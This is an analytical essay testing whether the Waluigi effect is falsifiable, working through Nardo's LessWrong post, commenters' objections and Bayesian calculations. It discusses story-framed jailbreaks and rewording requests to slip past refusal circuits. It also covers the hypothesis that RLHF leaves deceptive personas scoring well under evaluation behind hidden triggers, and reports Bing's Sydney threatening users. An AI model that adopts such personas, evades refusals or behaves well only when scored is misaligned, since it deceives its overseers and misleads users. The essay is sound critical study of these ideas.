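# Is the Waluigi effect testable, and does it apply beyond base models?

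## What does the persona-inversion hypothesis claim?

The persona-inversion hypothesis, which most people call the Waluigi effect, is a conjecture about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It holds that training a model toward a trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit. For example, a developer who trains a chatbot to be polite would also, without meaning to, make it easier to get rude responses from it. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, where the protagonist Luigi has an evil counterpart called Waluigi (Byrnes, *Waluigi Effect*, wiki of the web forum LessWrong, 2023).

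The best-known statement of the idea is *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay that Cleo Nardo published on LessWrong on 3 March 2023. Under Nardo's definition, once a developer has trained a model to have some desirable property P, it becomes easier to get the resulting chatbot to show "the exact opposite of property P". Nardo presented the effect as something several people had already noticed. Later that year, the academic paper *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) restated the definition with helpfulness as the property. Bereska and Gavves described the effect as an observed fact and cited only Nardo's post for it.

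The word "easier" in Nardo's claim calls for comparing the model before and after it is trained to behave. Byrnes defines the effect more loosely, as how easily a user can prompt a model to switch to a diametrically opposite personality. A model could fit Byrnes's definition and still count against Nardo's claim, since it might have switched at least as easily before that training.

Any test also has to separate how often a model misbehaves from how easily someone can make it misbehave. The default rate of a behaviour is how often it appears under ordinary prompts. The elicitation rate is how often it appears under a fixed set of prompts meant to produce it, and the elicitation effort is what it takes to reach a given elicitation rate, such as longer prompts, more attempts or more training examples. Training could reduce the default rate of rudeness almost to zero while raising its elicitation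 rate. That result would support the hypothesis, which makes no prediction about ordinary use.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a network on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict how a document continues by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). This produces a base model. Its training doesn't reward it for answering questions well. When asked for the capital of France, it continues with "Paris" because correct answers often follow questions on the internet. But wrong answers are often there too, as in Nardo's example of the colour that angers a bull, which many people wrongly believe is red. A stronger predictor is, if anything, more likely to repeat a common misconception, because that is what people usually write.

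Early users found that they could often get more accurate answers by opening the prompt with a description of a character, such as Alice, a smart and honest assistant with an encyclopaedia to hand, and then addressing their question to her. In real text, characters introduced that way do tend to answer correctly. Nardo argues that exaggerating the description can backfire, and gives the example of Jane, who has an IQ of 9000 and is perfectly honest and benevolent. Characters like Jane appear in bad fiction rather than in truthful documents, and the supposed geniuses of bad fiction make mistakes when the plot requires it, so Nardo expects Jane to answer worse than Alice. Adding a sentence that insists the story is completely true doesn't help, because that sentence is also part of the text and may be fiction too. For a base model, a character description is evidence about what sort of document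 this is, so it can make the answers its writer wanted less likely.

The second stage is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning. The most relevant variant here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People converse with the model and score its replies for qualities such as honesty and harmlessness. A separate model, the reward predictor, learns to predict these scores. The developers then adjust the language model so that its replies get high predicted scores.

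Writers disagree about how deeply this second stage changes the model. Bereska and Gavves describe RLHF as building an agent on top of the predictor, and they don't class GPT-4 as a pure text predictor because of its later training. Nardo treats RLHF, fine-tuning and clever prompting alike, as ways of applying pressure toward one character and away from others.

That picture of a model as a crowd of possible characters comes from simulator theory, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022. On this view, a language model imitates the many processes that could have written a text, weighted by how well each fits the text so far. Bereska and Gavves state the core hypothesis that a model trained only to predict text will, if optimized enough, simulate the causes that produced the text. Those causes are mostly people, such as a novelist, a chess commentator or a forum poster. The characters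 and things that appear in the simulation are called simulacra.

The weighting works roughly like Bayes' rule. Let X be one of the possible processes and P(X) its starting weight, which the training data and the design of the network determine. After some text has appeared,

weight of X ∝ P(X) × P(text so far | X)

and the model's probability for the next token is the average of what all the processes would write next, each counted by its weight. Nardo borrows a word from physics and calls this mixture a superposition. It follows that a prompt cannot summon a character directly. All it can do is lower the weight of the characters who would not have produced that text, and any character who would have produced it stays in the mixture, welcome or not.

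A predictor does not optimize for its characters' well-being, either. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a story's hero, who would be better off without enemies. An accurate predictor will still generate enemies, because stories contain them.

### The croissant example

In Nardo's example, someone who wants a chatbot that dislikes croissants writes a prompt in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one. Bob agrees and mocks France. Alice then tells him that he loves bacon and eggs, and Bob replies that a full English breakfast is the only breakfast for a patriot like him. The user's question becomes Alice's next line, and the model writes Bob's answer.

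Bob may be sincere, a man with strong views on pastry in a romantic comedy or an advertisement. Nardo's first impression was of a dystopian novel in which Bob lives under a breakfast tyranny, tells the breakfast police what they want to hear, and starts an uprising by the end. Nardo calls the sincere Bob, the character the prompt is meant to produce, the "luigi". The opposite character, the Bob who only pretends, is the "waluigi".

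Everything Bob has said so far fits both a sincere Bob and a pretender. Suppose, with invented figures, that the starting weights are 80 per cent for the sincere Bob and 20 per cent for the pretender. If both are equally likely to say these lines, the lines don't change the weights. If the pretender has a one in ten chance of confessing his love of croissants in the next reply, the chatbot has a 2 per cent chance of confessing. Further vows of loyalty to bacon are little evidence that Bob is sincere, because a frightened pretender would make them too.

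The example is a thought experiment, and Nardo reports no output from the prompt. It also concerns a prompt, while the definition concerns training, so applying it to the definition assumes that prompting and training apply the same kind of pressure. The story about Bob could be right and still not carry over to a model whose developers have changed its weights. A smaller mismatch is that Nardo describes the pretender more as a rebel or a criminal than as an evil twin, and a rebel against the breakfast laws is not obviously the "exact opposite" of a man who dislikes croissants.

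### Why the opposite might come closer

Nardo gives three explanations and regards them as one explanation in different words.

Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them, because people rarely forbid what nobody does. A visitor who finds a notice on a web forum forbidding any discussion of pink elephants will reasonably conclude that the members often discuss pink elephants. This everyday form of the argument is the strongest because it doesn't depend on a plot or a villain, only on violations being more common near a rule than in text at large. A good predictor will learn this correlation and, Nardo argues, extend it to rules it has never met before. If so, a developer who fills a chatbot's instructions with prohibitions makes them resemble the documents in which rules are often broken.

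The next explanation is that reversing a character's traits takes much less information than specifying them. Nardo pictures a character as a list of traits, each with a number for its sign and strength. ChatGPT might be polite at +0.8, smart at +0.3, deceitful at −0.2 and racist at −0.7. Describing what politeness means in every situation where it matters would take an enormous amount of text, but recording whether a character is polite takes only a single number, perhaps a single bit. Nardo states this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description, and adds that the model's own starting weights are probably the better measure. Either way, once the developer has located the trait, a user who wants the reverse only has to change its sign.

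A commenter under the post made a similar argument without the mathematics. A friendly model has to know which behaviour is unfriendly in order to avoid it, so we would expect its ideas of friendliness and unfriendliness to become clearer together. The commenter left open how much a clearer idea of unfriendliness raises the chance of unfriendly behaviour. That is a large gap, because a model can know what an insult is without being inclined to use one.

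Lastly, stories pair protagonists with antagonists. Nardo's example is *101 Dalmatians*. Roger and Anita love dogs, show compassion, enjoy simple pleasures and want a family. Cruella De Vil hates dogs, is cruel, wants money and furs, and has no children. Nobody would expect to find Cruella in a random document, but she is nearly predictable once Roger and Anita have been described, because a viewer could sketch her by reversing each of their qualities. A model that has learned from many books can make the same guess. This example illustrates the hypothesis that a full description of the intended character raises the probability of its inverse.

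These seem less like one explanation than Nardo suggests. Cruella is a second character who enters the story, while the pretending Bob was there from the start. Also, if the effect comes from storytellers' habits, it should be weaker in a model trained without fiction. Another commenter asked whether jailbreaks, the prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules, would fail on such a model. If the argument from traits and signs is right, removing fiction should make no difference, because a model has to learn what politeness is whatever text it trains on.

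### Three claims under one name

Nardo's post contains more than its definition, and people who argue about the Waluigi effect are often arguing about different parts of it.

The core hypothesis is the elicitation claim that after a model is trained toward a trait, the opposite trait is easier to elicit than before. Nardo's evidence is the many jailbreaks then circulating on Twitter. Nardo argues that many of them work by treating the chatbot the way fiction treats a rebel, which brings out a badly behaved character that was already in the mixture, rather than by tricking a well-behaved character into behaving badly. On 2 March 2023, Nardo wrote and tried a jailbreak based on this principle, and took its success as good evidence that simulator theory explains the effect.

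The collapse claim, which Nardo calls a tentative conjecture, is that over a long conversation a model tends to switch to the opposite character and stay there. The argument is that a single confession rules out the sincere Bob, but loyal talk never rules out the pretender, because a pretender would talk loyally too. Nardo supports the claim with a collection of published conversations in which "Sydney", Microsoft's Bing chatbot, turned rude or rebellious and, by Nardo's reading, never switched back.

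Nardo is much less tentative about RLHF, claiming that it fails to remove deceptive opposite characters and may even favour them. The argument is that a deceptive character that knows it is being evaluated gives the approved answers, scores as highly as the sincere character and so survives training. Nardo also cites experiments by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which several worrying traits, including a stated preference not to be shut down, generally increased with the amount of RLHF. Nardo further cites janus's remarks that RLHF makes a model more likely to fall into states that it does not leave, but is unsure how relevant they are. Nardo concludes that, if the theory is correct, RLHF is "irreparably inadequate" as a way of aligning AI with human intentions and probably makes a catastrophe more likely.

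Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. For example, a developer could train a model to be polite and try the same hundred provocations on it before and after training.

Suppose the provocations drew five rude replies before training and fifteen after it, but the model was polite again by its next reply each time. Suppose also that no hidden character is involved, and that the model produces rudeness on request because training taught it what rudeness is. In this case, only the elicitation claim holds.

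Suppose the number of rude replies falls from five to one, but conversations lasting many hours tend to turn rude eventually and stay rude. If a round of RLHF then removes the problem permanently, the results would confirm only the collapse claim.

In the last case, RLHF leaves a pretender in place with a very small weight, behind a trigger that none of the hundred provocations contains. The elicitation rate drops and long conversations stay polite. The RLHF claim is true in this case, which may be the most dangerous of the three because the developer's test doesn't detect the pretender.

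A transcript in which a chatbot turns nasty and stays nasty is therefore relevant to the collapse claim, but it doesn't show whether training made the turn any easier. Testing that requires running the hundred provocations on the untrained model too.

### The objections

Commenters under Nardo's post raised the three main objections. The first is that the hypothesis may be able to explain any bad output after the fact. One commenter, who had watched chatbots return to ordinary helpfulness after a lapse, asked what specific predictions it makes that anyone could test directly. The second is that it may rest on metaphor instead of measured elicitation rates. One reader wanted a precise theory behind phrases such as "attractor states", and another called the evidence weak and thought it came largely from the Bing story. The third is that it may describe base models but not heavily post-trained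 assistants. Another commenter predicted that the collapse, if it was real, would mostly go away once models trained on more conversations with helpful AI assistants.

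## Can the hypothesis explain any bad output after the fact?

The commenter who asked Nardo for testable predictions raised an old problem in the philosophy of science. Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. One of his targets was Alfred Adler's psychology, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that feelings of inferiority drove both men, the first to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted how far the Sun bends starlight. If astronomers had found no bending when they measured it during the eclipse of 1919, the theory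 would have been in serious trouble.

Scientists don't usually drop a theory at the first bad result, though, and Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, thought they were often right not to. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Both proposals were respectable because astronomers could test them by looking for the planet where it was predicted to be. A change made to save a theory is ad hoc if it only explains away the bad result and provides no new way to test the theory.

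A theory predicts a result if its supporters are committed to that result beforehand, and accommodates it if they work out afterwards how the theory could have produced it. Accommodation is weaker evidence, since a flexible enough theory could have accommodated the opposite result too. Anyone can call a polite chatbot's burst of rudeness the Waluigi effect, but it is harder to name, before the conversation starts, something the chatbot could do that would count against the hypothesis.

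### The assistant that came back

The collapse claim implies that a chatbot that has switched to the opposite character will tend to stay there, so a quick return to normal would seem to count against it. The commenter had seen this happen with the jailbreak published in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. It got one harmful reply out of ChatGPT, but the well-behaved assistant returned when the commenter made further requests. The commenter added that this wasn't a rigorous test.

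Nardo replied that ChatGPT is a slightly different case because RLHF has built circuits (parts of the network that do a particular job) into it that a base model lacks. On this account, one circuit detects improper questions and triggers another that makes the model break character and reset, so the user only has to reword the request so the detector misses it. Nardo also asked why anyone should think that the character refusing the second request was the intended character and not a deceptive opposite character.

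The two answers are hard to reconcile. If a circuit reset the model, the opposite character is gone, and ChatGPT has a way out of a state that the collapse claim treats as permanent. If a deceptive character is still there, nothing was reset. Nardo gave no evidence for either answer. One commenter asked whether anybody had found these circuits. Another doubted that they were a designed feature and suggested that the model had simply switched from writing a story to writing a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, which would involve no hidden character.

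The commenter who had reported the return gave three reasons for believing that the intended character was back. The commenter preferred simpler explanations in general, and argued that the intended character takes less computation than a deceptive opposite, which has to work out what the intended character would say and then decide whether to say it. (The commenter compared this to an argument in AI safety that a system with good goals runs faster than one that only pretends to have them.) The commenter also argued that almost everything ChatGPT did, across millions of conversations, looked like the work of a helpful assistant, so any given behaviour probably was. The commenter was about 90 per cent confident that the character was not deceptive.

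The argument from millions of conversations is weaker than it looks. Somebody who suspects that deceptive characters behave well most of the time won't accept any amount of good behaviour as evidence of sincerity. The average conversation may also be a poor guide to the unusual case of a character that broke the rules a minute ago. The point about computation is plausible, but nobody in the discussion measured anything. The argument from simplicity is the best of the three, because both readings explain the refusal and the deceptive one adds an unnecessary hidden motive.

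The deceptive reading also undermines the collapse claim's logic. Bob has a reason to pretend only while the breakfast police believe him. A commenter defending the claim relied on this, writing that an opposite character who has already revealed himself has no reason to act like the intended one. That is why the switch was supposed to last. If an exposed character can go back to pretending, the switch might be permanent without showing in the transcript.

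Nardo's response to another objection suggests a way to settle the matter. A commenter noted that fiction also has good characters who pretend to be bad, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*, so a chatbot that turned nasty might later reveal that it had been friendly all along. Nardo agreed that the mixture would contain double agents, triple agents and so on, but guessed that their weight was small. Nardo added that a double agent would still be deceptive and manipulative and, most importantly, would still hand over the information that OpenAI had tried to block. A user can observe whether a chatbot hands over that information. By that standard, the character that refused the commenter's second request was not behaving like an opposite character of any kind, and the refusal should have counted against the collapse claim.

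Nardo's question to the commenter removes that standard. A rude reply reveals the opposite character, while a polite one, even straight after a rude one, may come from the opposite character pretending to be polite. No transcript that a chatbot could produce can then count against the claim. The pretending Bob was in the theory from the start, so Nardo did not invent the deceptive character to escape the objection. The ad hoc step was to let Bob resume his pretence after he had been caught, without saying how anyone could tell that he had resumed it.

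### Which opposite?

Nardo's definition refers to the "exact opposite" of a desirable property, which works for politeness but less well for most of what developers train. If a church trains a chatbot to preach the Christian gospel, arguing for atheism looks like the opposite, but so does preaching Satanism. Someone who thinks the essence of preaching is moral seriousness might choose a nihilist or a comedian as the opposite, and someone who thinks it is sincerity might choose a preacher who believes none of it. Other traits seem to have no opposite. A chatbot trained to answer in English could answer in French, in gibberish or not at all, and none of these is the opposite of answering in English. In such a case, the hypothesis is reduced to the different and less interesting claim that training makes the chatbot less reliable.

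The list of traits and signs in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* doesn't solve this. Nardo describes ChatGPT's character with five traits, giving positive values to polite, politically liberal and smart, and negative values to racist and deceitful. Reversing one or more of the five signs can produce 2⁵ − 1 = 31 different characters. Only one of these is the exact opposite, and it is rude, conservative, racist, stupid and deceitful. But the persona that Nardo calls "the perfect waluigi" to ChatGPT's training was a cheerful rebel, produced by a well-known jailbreak, that did things OpenAI's rules forbade. A commenter described it as ChatGPT with less filtering, still friendly and informative, which would mean that most of the signs had not changed.

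A tester who chooses the opposite after seeing the results can nearly always find one that seems to support the hypothesis. Suppose a developer trains the preaching chatbot, and the training has no real effect on any of ten candidate opposites, but each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to become easier to elicit by luck. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one appears to rise is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A tester who then called that candidate the true opposite would report a positive result even though the training had no effect.

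This weakness is easy to fix. Before training starts, the tester can list the behaviours that will count as the opposite of the desired trait, then check the model against that list before and after training. The hypothesis would then apply only to traits with an opposite most people would recognize, such as politeness, honesty or obedience. That is a much narrower claim than one about every desirable property, but it covers the traits developers worry about most.

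### When a jailbreak fails

Another commenter thought the theory "eminently testable" and immediately tried to test it. The commenter started with Nardo's published jailbreak, got ChatGPT to give some information it would normally withhold, and then extended the story so that the character had to prove his loyalty by discussing a forbidden subject. ChatGPT refused. The commenter wondered whether OpenAI had blocked the method or the prompt wasn't good enough.

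Nardo took the second view. On this account, a jailbreak works only if the forbidden behaviour is part of the plot. Nardo argued that a story would not naturally make a character prove his loyalty twice on the same page with nothing happening in between. The model therefore gives less weight to the possibility that the text is ordinary amateur fiction, and becomes more likely to break character. Nardo's own prompt read more like a story that somebody might post online. Nardo admitted that this explanation sounded vague and might read too much into the results, and said the aim had only been to gather weak evidence.

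If jailbreaks work by resembling stories, then better stories should make better jailbreaks, a prediction that could turn out to be false. But Nardo said that the commenter's prompt had looked less promising on a first reading only after learning that it had failed. The post itself presents the success of Nardo's prompt as good evidence for simulator theory. If a success supports the theory and a failure only shows that the story was bad, neither result can count against the theory. Having judges rate the stories before anybody tries them would remove the problem.

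In the commenter's first exchange, the reply that gave away the withheld information ended with a warning that acting on it was illegal and a lecture on respecting the law, which neither of them discussed. Nardo argued that once a reply includes something the intended character would never say, that character is gone from the mixture for good. Here the intended character, or something that sounded just like it, was back a sentence later. Someone who believes in hidden opposites could say that the lecture was part of the act, but it seems strange to keep up an act after giving the information away.

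### Sydney and the newspapers

According to Nardo, Bing's chatbot Sydney never turned friendly again once it had turned hostile, as one would expect from the collapse claim. But *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* explains this one-way change by saying that "rude people are sometimes rude and sometimes polite". If so, a hostile Sydney should have been polite some of the time. The post treats the absence of polite replies as confirmation even though its explanation allows for them, so it is unclear which transcripts would have counted against the claim.

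The commenter who had seen ChatGPT recover also disputed the observation. In some of the Bing conversations, the commenter wrote, the chatbot eventually went back to being a fairly normal assistant, gave a stock apology about not knowing how to discuss the topic, and needed coaxing before it would misbehave again. The conversation that Nardo singled out was a quarrel that started with a question about when a film was showing. The user never tried to steer the chatbot back to being helpful, so we can't tell whether steering would have worked.

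These transcripts also came from a list of examples of Bing behaving badly, which would leave out pleasant conversations. A user who has just been threatened is likely to take a screenshot and stop, so the transcript would end before any recovery. Another commenter argued that safety training had made bad behaviour harder to elicit, and that each success drew more attention because it was more remarkable. Many alarming screenshots could therefore appear even while the elicitation rate was falling.

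The cause of Sydney's behaviour is equally uncertain. Nardo suggested that RLHF might be making chatbots worse, which would explain why Bing was so aggressive. A commenter replied that, according to popular speculation on the forum, Bing's model had received little or no RLHF. If so, RLHF hadn't made Sydney worse, and Sydney might have been hostile because it was a purer simulator than ChatGPT. Another commenter thought the cause might be bad fine-tuning, and pointed out that ChatGPT seemed to have become more robust through the same kind of training. So Sydney could illustrate the Waluigi effect whether its training had included a lot of RLHF or none. Its behaviour couldn't support any claim about the effects of training until somebody knew how Microsoft had trained the model.

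The label spread to cases where it is hard to find an inverted trait at all. The LessWrong wiki page by Byrnes includes an example, based on purported screenshots, in which a user asked Sydney to write a story about itself. Sydney wrote about a chatbot that is bound by rules and wants to be free of them. Nardo's theory would lead us to expect a rebel in the story, but Sydney did what the user asked, and writing about a rebel is not the same as rebelling. An obedient assistant with an ordinary sense of plot could have written the same story.

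By May 2023 the phrase had reached the business press. *Will A.I. go rogue like Waluigi from Mario Bros* (Bove, 2023), an article in *Fortune*, described the effect as AI systems going rogue and producing the opposite of what users were looking for. Its examples were Bing threatening users and calling them liars when Bing was wrong, and ChatGPT taking on a persona that defended Hitler after users tricked it. It also mentions attempts to manipulate users and "blatant lies". The ChatGPT example doesn't fit the article's own definition, because the users got what they were looking for. Wrong statements can occur without a hidden character, since a base model repeats mistakes that are common in its training text and any model can recall a date incorrectly. Bove adds that developers attribute these episodes to growing pains, an explanation about as hard to test as the Waluigi effect.

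Nardo isn't responsible for how a magazine used the idea. But false statements, threats and villains played at a user's request have different causes and need different fixes, so a developer learns very little about what went wrong from a name that covers all three. Using one name also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each new embarrassing output counts as another example.

### What hidden opposites do to the evidence

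Some invented numbers show how much is lost. Let the collapse claim predict that the chatbot will visibly switch to the opposite character in 30 per cent of long conversations, and let a rival theory, on which chatbots only have occasional lapses, predict 5 per cent. A tester runs 20 independent conversations and sees no switch in any of them. The probability of that result is

under the collapse claim: 0.70²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

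under the rival: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Dividing the second by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 450 in favour of the rival. By Bayes' rule, this ratio multiplies whatever odds a person gave the rival before. Someone who began with 9 to 1 odds in favour of the collapse claim should end up, after twenty conversations, with odds of about 50 to 1 against it.

Supporters could add that opposite characters often stay hidden, so the model may have switched in 30 per cent of the conversations, or in all of them, without most of the switches showing. If that lowers the predicted visible rate to 5 per cent, the 20 conversations with no visible switch are equally probable under both theories. The ratio is then 1, and the result doesn't help the tester choose between them. If supporters can choose the visible rate after seeing the result, they can set it to zero, and the same 20 conversations then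 favour the collapse claim by nearly 3 to 1.

That last move is cheating, and there is a standard way to penalise it. A supporter who has no idea what the visible rate is should treat every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The probability of 20 quiet conversations is then the average of (1 − r)²⁰ over all rates r, which is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The probability under the rival hypothesis was 36 per cent, so the result favours the rival by about 7.5 to 1. Vagueness counts against a theory even when the theory rules nothing out, because a theory that allows for every result can't give much probability to the one that happens.

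Assuming hidden opposites protects the collapse claim from a bad result, but it also stops a good result from supporting the claim. If 6 of the 20 conversations had switched, the result would have favoured the strict version of the claim over the rival by about 650 to 1. The version with a visible rate of 5 per cent would have gained no support over the rival, because both predict the same observations.

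The same arithmetic applies to the Sydney transcripts. If people post a conversation only when the chatbot has turned hostile, then every posted conversation contains a switch, whichever theory is true. The ratio is again 1, and adding more transcripts selected this way would not change it.

The hypothesis can fail a test only if the tester decides in advance what counts as a long conversation. Nardo wrote that a model will eventually collapse if the user keeps talking to it, and later said in a comment that the opposite character might also appear immediately. Without a set length, early and late switches both fit these claims, and a conversation with no switch may have ended too soon.

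### Two replies

One reply is that simulator theory is a framework, and nobody should expect a framework to be falsifiable on its own. Lakatos would have partly agreed. He thought that scientists normally protect the core of a research programme and test the more specific hypotheses around it, and that a programme is healthy as long as those hypotheses keep yielding new predictions that turn out to be true. One model can be divided into characters in many ways, which makes the framework even looser, but a loose framework can still produce strict hypotheses.

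One commenter on Nardo's post, for example, conjectured that training could build a circuit that produces good behaviour when some internal quantity is positive and the reverse of that behaviour when it is negative. If the quantity is always positive during RLHF, the harmful half of the circuit is never active, so training never corrects it. The commenter called this a concrete conjecture that might be falsified, and had already checked parts of it. In one check, a small agent learned to balance a pole on a cart while receiving an extra input, and it became incompetent when that input moved far from its training value. Someone replied that incompetence is the zero point, and that the opposite of competence would be competence used for a bad end. The commenter promised to build a proper demonstration and report back whether it worked or not.

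That exchange went better than the one about the returning assistant. The commenter said what should happen inside the network, the critic gave a reason why the early result fell short, and both would have recognized a success. The exchange also shows that people can agree on a definition of "opposite" if they want to, and that a definition can rule out a result that looks favourable.

The reply works best for the elicitation claim, which would be refuted if the elicitation rate stayed the same or fell after training. Hidden characters couldn't explain away such a result, because a character that never shows itself doesn't raise the rate. Several commenters saw that the claim could be tested. One asked whether GPT showed more of the opposite behaviour after RLHF than before, and another wanted Nardo to register predictions and then test base models and fine-tuned models blind.

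The reply is a weaker defense of the framework itself. Nardo treated a successful jailbreak as evidence for simulator theory, so the failure of one of the theory's hypotheses should count as some evidence against it. The elicitation claim could also be true for reasons unrelated to simulated characters, for example because training teaches the model what rudeness is. In that case, a positive result would support the hypothesis but not the framework.

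The other reply is that critics soon found mistakes in the collapse claim, which they couldn't have done if it were empty. Several commenters showed that the premises don't imply an inevitable collapse, and Nardo conceded that the argument had been "sloppy". Nardo also dropped the word "inevitable" and allowed that a model might instead get stuck in other ways, such as repeating the same word for ever, concessions that people defending a dogma don't usually make.

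But the commenters refuted an argument for the collapse claim, and that doesn't show the claim itself is testable. Logicians have found errors in proofs of God's existence, for example, without making God's existence testable by experiment. To show that the collapse claim has content, a defender needs to identify an observation that would count against it. The returning assistant was the best candidate anyone offered, and Nardo replied that the assistant might be lying.

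One of Nardo's revisions made the hypothesis harder to test. When a commenter showed that each loyal reply should make a sincere character more likely, Nardo answered that training had already eliminated the opposite characters who slip up at random. The only ones left, he said, were deceptive from the beginning, each waiting for a different trigger phrase. Loyal replies are not evidence against such a character, and neither is a failed attempt to trigger it, since the tester may have used the wrong phrase. Le Verrier predicted where his planets would be, so astronomers knew where to look, but Nardo doesn't list the phrases a tester should try. The original collapse claim was testable and probably wrong, but no transcript could refute the revised one.

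The RLHF claim is the most exposed to the objection because it concerns characters that give approved answers while they are being scored. A commenter asked why the argument should apply only to opposite characters, since a character that plans to behave well for now and rant about toaster ovens later would also score well in training, yet nobody worries about it. The commenter added that high scores alone don't show that RLHF strengthens a character, because training can't strengthen it relative to the intended character unless the two affect the output differently during training. Nardo offered an analogy in which someone kills the badly behaved members of a population and the survivors learn to hide, but said readers could probably ignore it if it couldn't be turned into an account of how networks learn.

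None of this makes the RLHF claim false. A model could contain a harmful behaviour behind a trigger that nobody has tried, and a developer would be unwise to dismiss that possibility because it is hard to test. Evidence would have to come from inside the network or from finding the trigger. One commenter complained in 2023 that such evidence was impossible to get because OpenAI didn't give outsiders access to its models. Developers have since published the weights of many post-trained models, so researchers can now look inside them. They would still need to know how a deceptive character differs, inside the network, from a sincere one that gives the same answers.

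## Do its mathematical arguments hold, or are they metaphors?

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* states its collapse claim as "The waluigi eigen-simulacra are attractor states of the LLM". When a reader asked for a precise theory behind such phrases, Nardo replied that the post could have avoided the technical terms, because they suggest "a level of mathematical rigour that doesn't actually exist", but that Nardo hoped people would interpret them loosely.

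The prefix "eigen" adds nothing, because in linear algebra an eigenvector is a direction that an operation stretches without turning, and Nardo never specifies an operation. "Superposition" suggests quantum mechanics, where the parts of a state can cancel each other out, but the weights in simulator theory are ordinary probabilities, which can't. One commenter thought the word unnecessary because nobody was doing quantum physics, and another defended it as a standard term in linear algebra. Nardo only needs it to mean a weighted average, and that use is harmless, but Nardo also took the physics seriously in guessing that double and triple agents "probably interfere with each other".

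The term "attractor" matters more because the collapse claim depends on it. In mathematics, an attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves toward from anywhere nearby and then stays in. Nardo later wondered in a comment whether this was the wrong word. The idea, which is precise enough to check, was that the intended character's weight can only grow slowly and that growth can always be reversed, while the opposite character's weight can jump to 100 per cent in one token and stay there.

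### Does a long conversation have to collapse?

Nardo argues that the chatbot must eventually confess, because it has some chance of confessing at every reply and can't take a confession back. This would be right if the chance stayed the same. A chatbot with a 25 per cent chance of confessing at each reply would have about a 6 per cent chance of getting through ten replies without confessing, and almost no chance of getting through a hundred.

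A commenter used a toy example to show that the chance doesn't stay the same. The intended character always says A. The opposite character says A half the time and B half the time, and the two start with equal weights. The first output therefore has a 25 per cent chance of being B. But the intended character is twice as likely as the opposite to say A, so each A doubles the odds in its favour. After n outputs of A in a row,

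weight of the opposite character = 1/(2ⁿ + 1)

This is 1/3 after one A, 1/5 after two and 1/1025 after ten. The chance that the next output is B is half the weight, so it falls from 1/4 to 1/6, then 1/10, then 1/18. The probability that B never appears is

3/4 × 5/6 × 9/10 × 17/18 × … = 1/2

The chance of seeing B therefore approaches 50 per cent as the conversation gets longer, but never exceeds it. It reaches 44 per cent by the third output and 49.95 per cent by the tenth, so a conversation that hasn't produced B in ten outputs will almost certainly never produce it.

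Drawing outputs one at a time from a mixture and updating the weights after each gives the same results as picking one character by a coin toss at the start and keeping it. Half of the conversations get the intended character, which never says B. The first commenter to object pointed out that, to make B certain, Nardo would have to assume that the intended character started with no weight.

Nardo conceded the point and added that the weights of a perfect Bayesian predictor with unlimited memory must form a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In the toy example, the opposite character's weight starts at 1/2. It has a 3/4 chance of falling to 1/3 and a 1/4 chance of jumping to 1, so its expected next value is (3/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 1) = 1/2. Nardo was right that the weight falls in small steps and rises in leaps, but the leaps are rare enough that the weight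 does not drift toward the opposite character on average.

The original post also correctly connects this lopsidedness to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average output provides for the process that produced it over some rival. When the opposite character is speaking, the divergence is infinite, because it will sooner or later say something that the intended character never would. When the intended character is speaking, the divergence is one bit per output. Nardo wrongly treats one bit as nothing, but ten such outputs favor the intended character by 1,024 to 1.

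Both the argument and its refutation assume that the intended character never says B. Real language models give every token some probability, so a more realistic assumption is that the intended character says B once in 10,000 outputs. B is then certain to appear eventually, as Nardo claimed, but it no longer rules out the intended character. After twenty As in a row, the odds against the opposite character are about a million to one. A single B makes the opposite character 5,000 times more likely relative to the intended one, which still leaves odds of about 200 to 1 against it, so the conversation continues as before.

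### What if the model forgets?

Several commenters tried to repair the argument by pointing out that a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. If the window holds ten outputs, only the last ten As can count as evidence, however long the chatbot has been loyal. The opposite character's weight therefore never falls below 1/1025, and the chance of a B never falls below 1/2050. With that minimum chance at every output, a B is certain to appear eventually, and the first will arrive after about 2,050 outputs on average. The commenter who proposed this also assumed that the opposite character, once exposed, says B every time. The window then always contains a B, and the intended character can't come back.

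Nardo accepted the repair and restated it as the claim that a limited context window favours characters that can reveal themselves in a short text over those whose sincerity only a long record could show.

The repair is valid, but its practical importance depends on the length of the window and on how well the opposite character imitates the intended one. Let s be the chance that the opposite character says B at any output, and k the number of outputs in the window. If the starting weights are equal and the window is full of As, the average wait for a B is

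(1/s) × (1 + 1/(1 − s)ᵏ)

The table gives the wait, in outputs, for a few values.

| Chance that the opposite says B | Window of 10 | Window of 100 | Window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,050 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³⁰¹ |
| 10% | 39 | 376,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 1% | 211 | 373 | 2.3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,010 | 2,105 | 3,720 |

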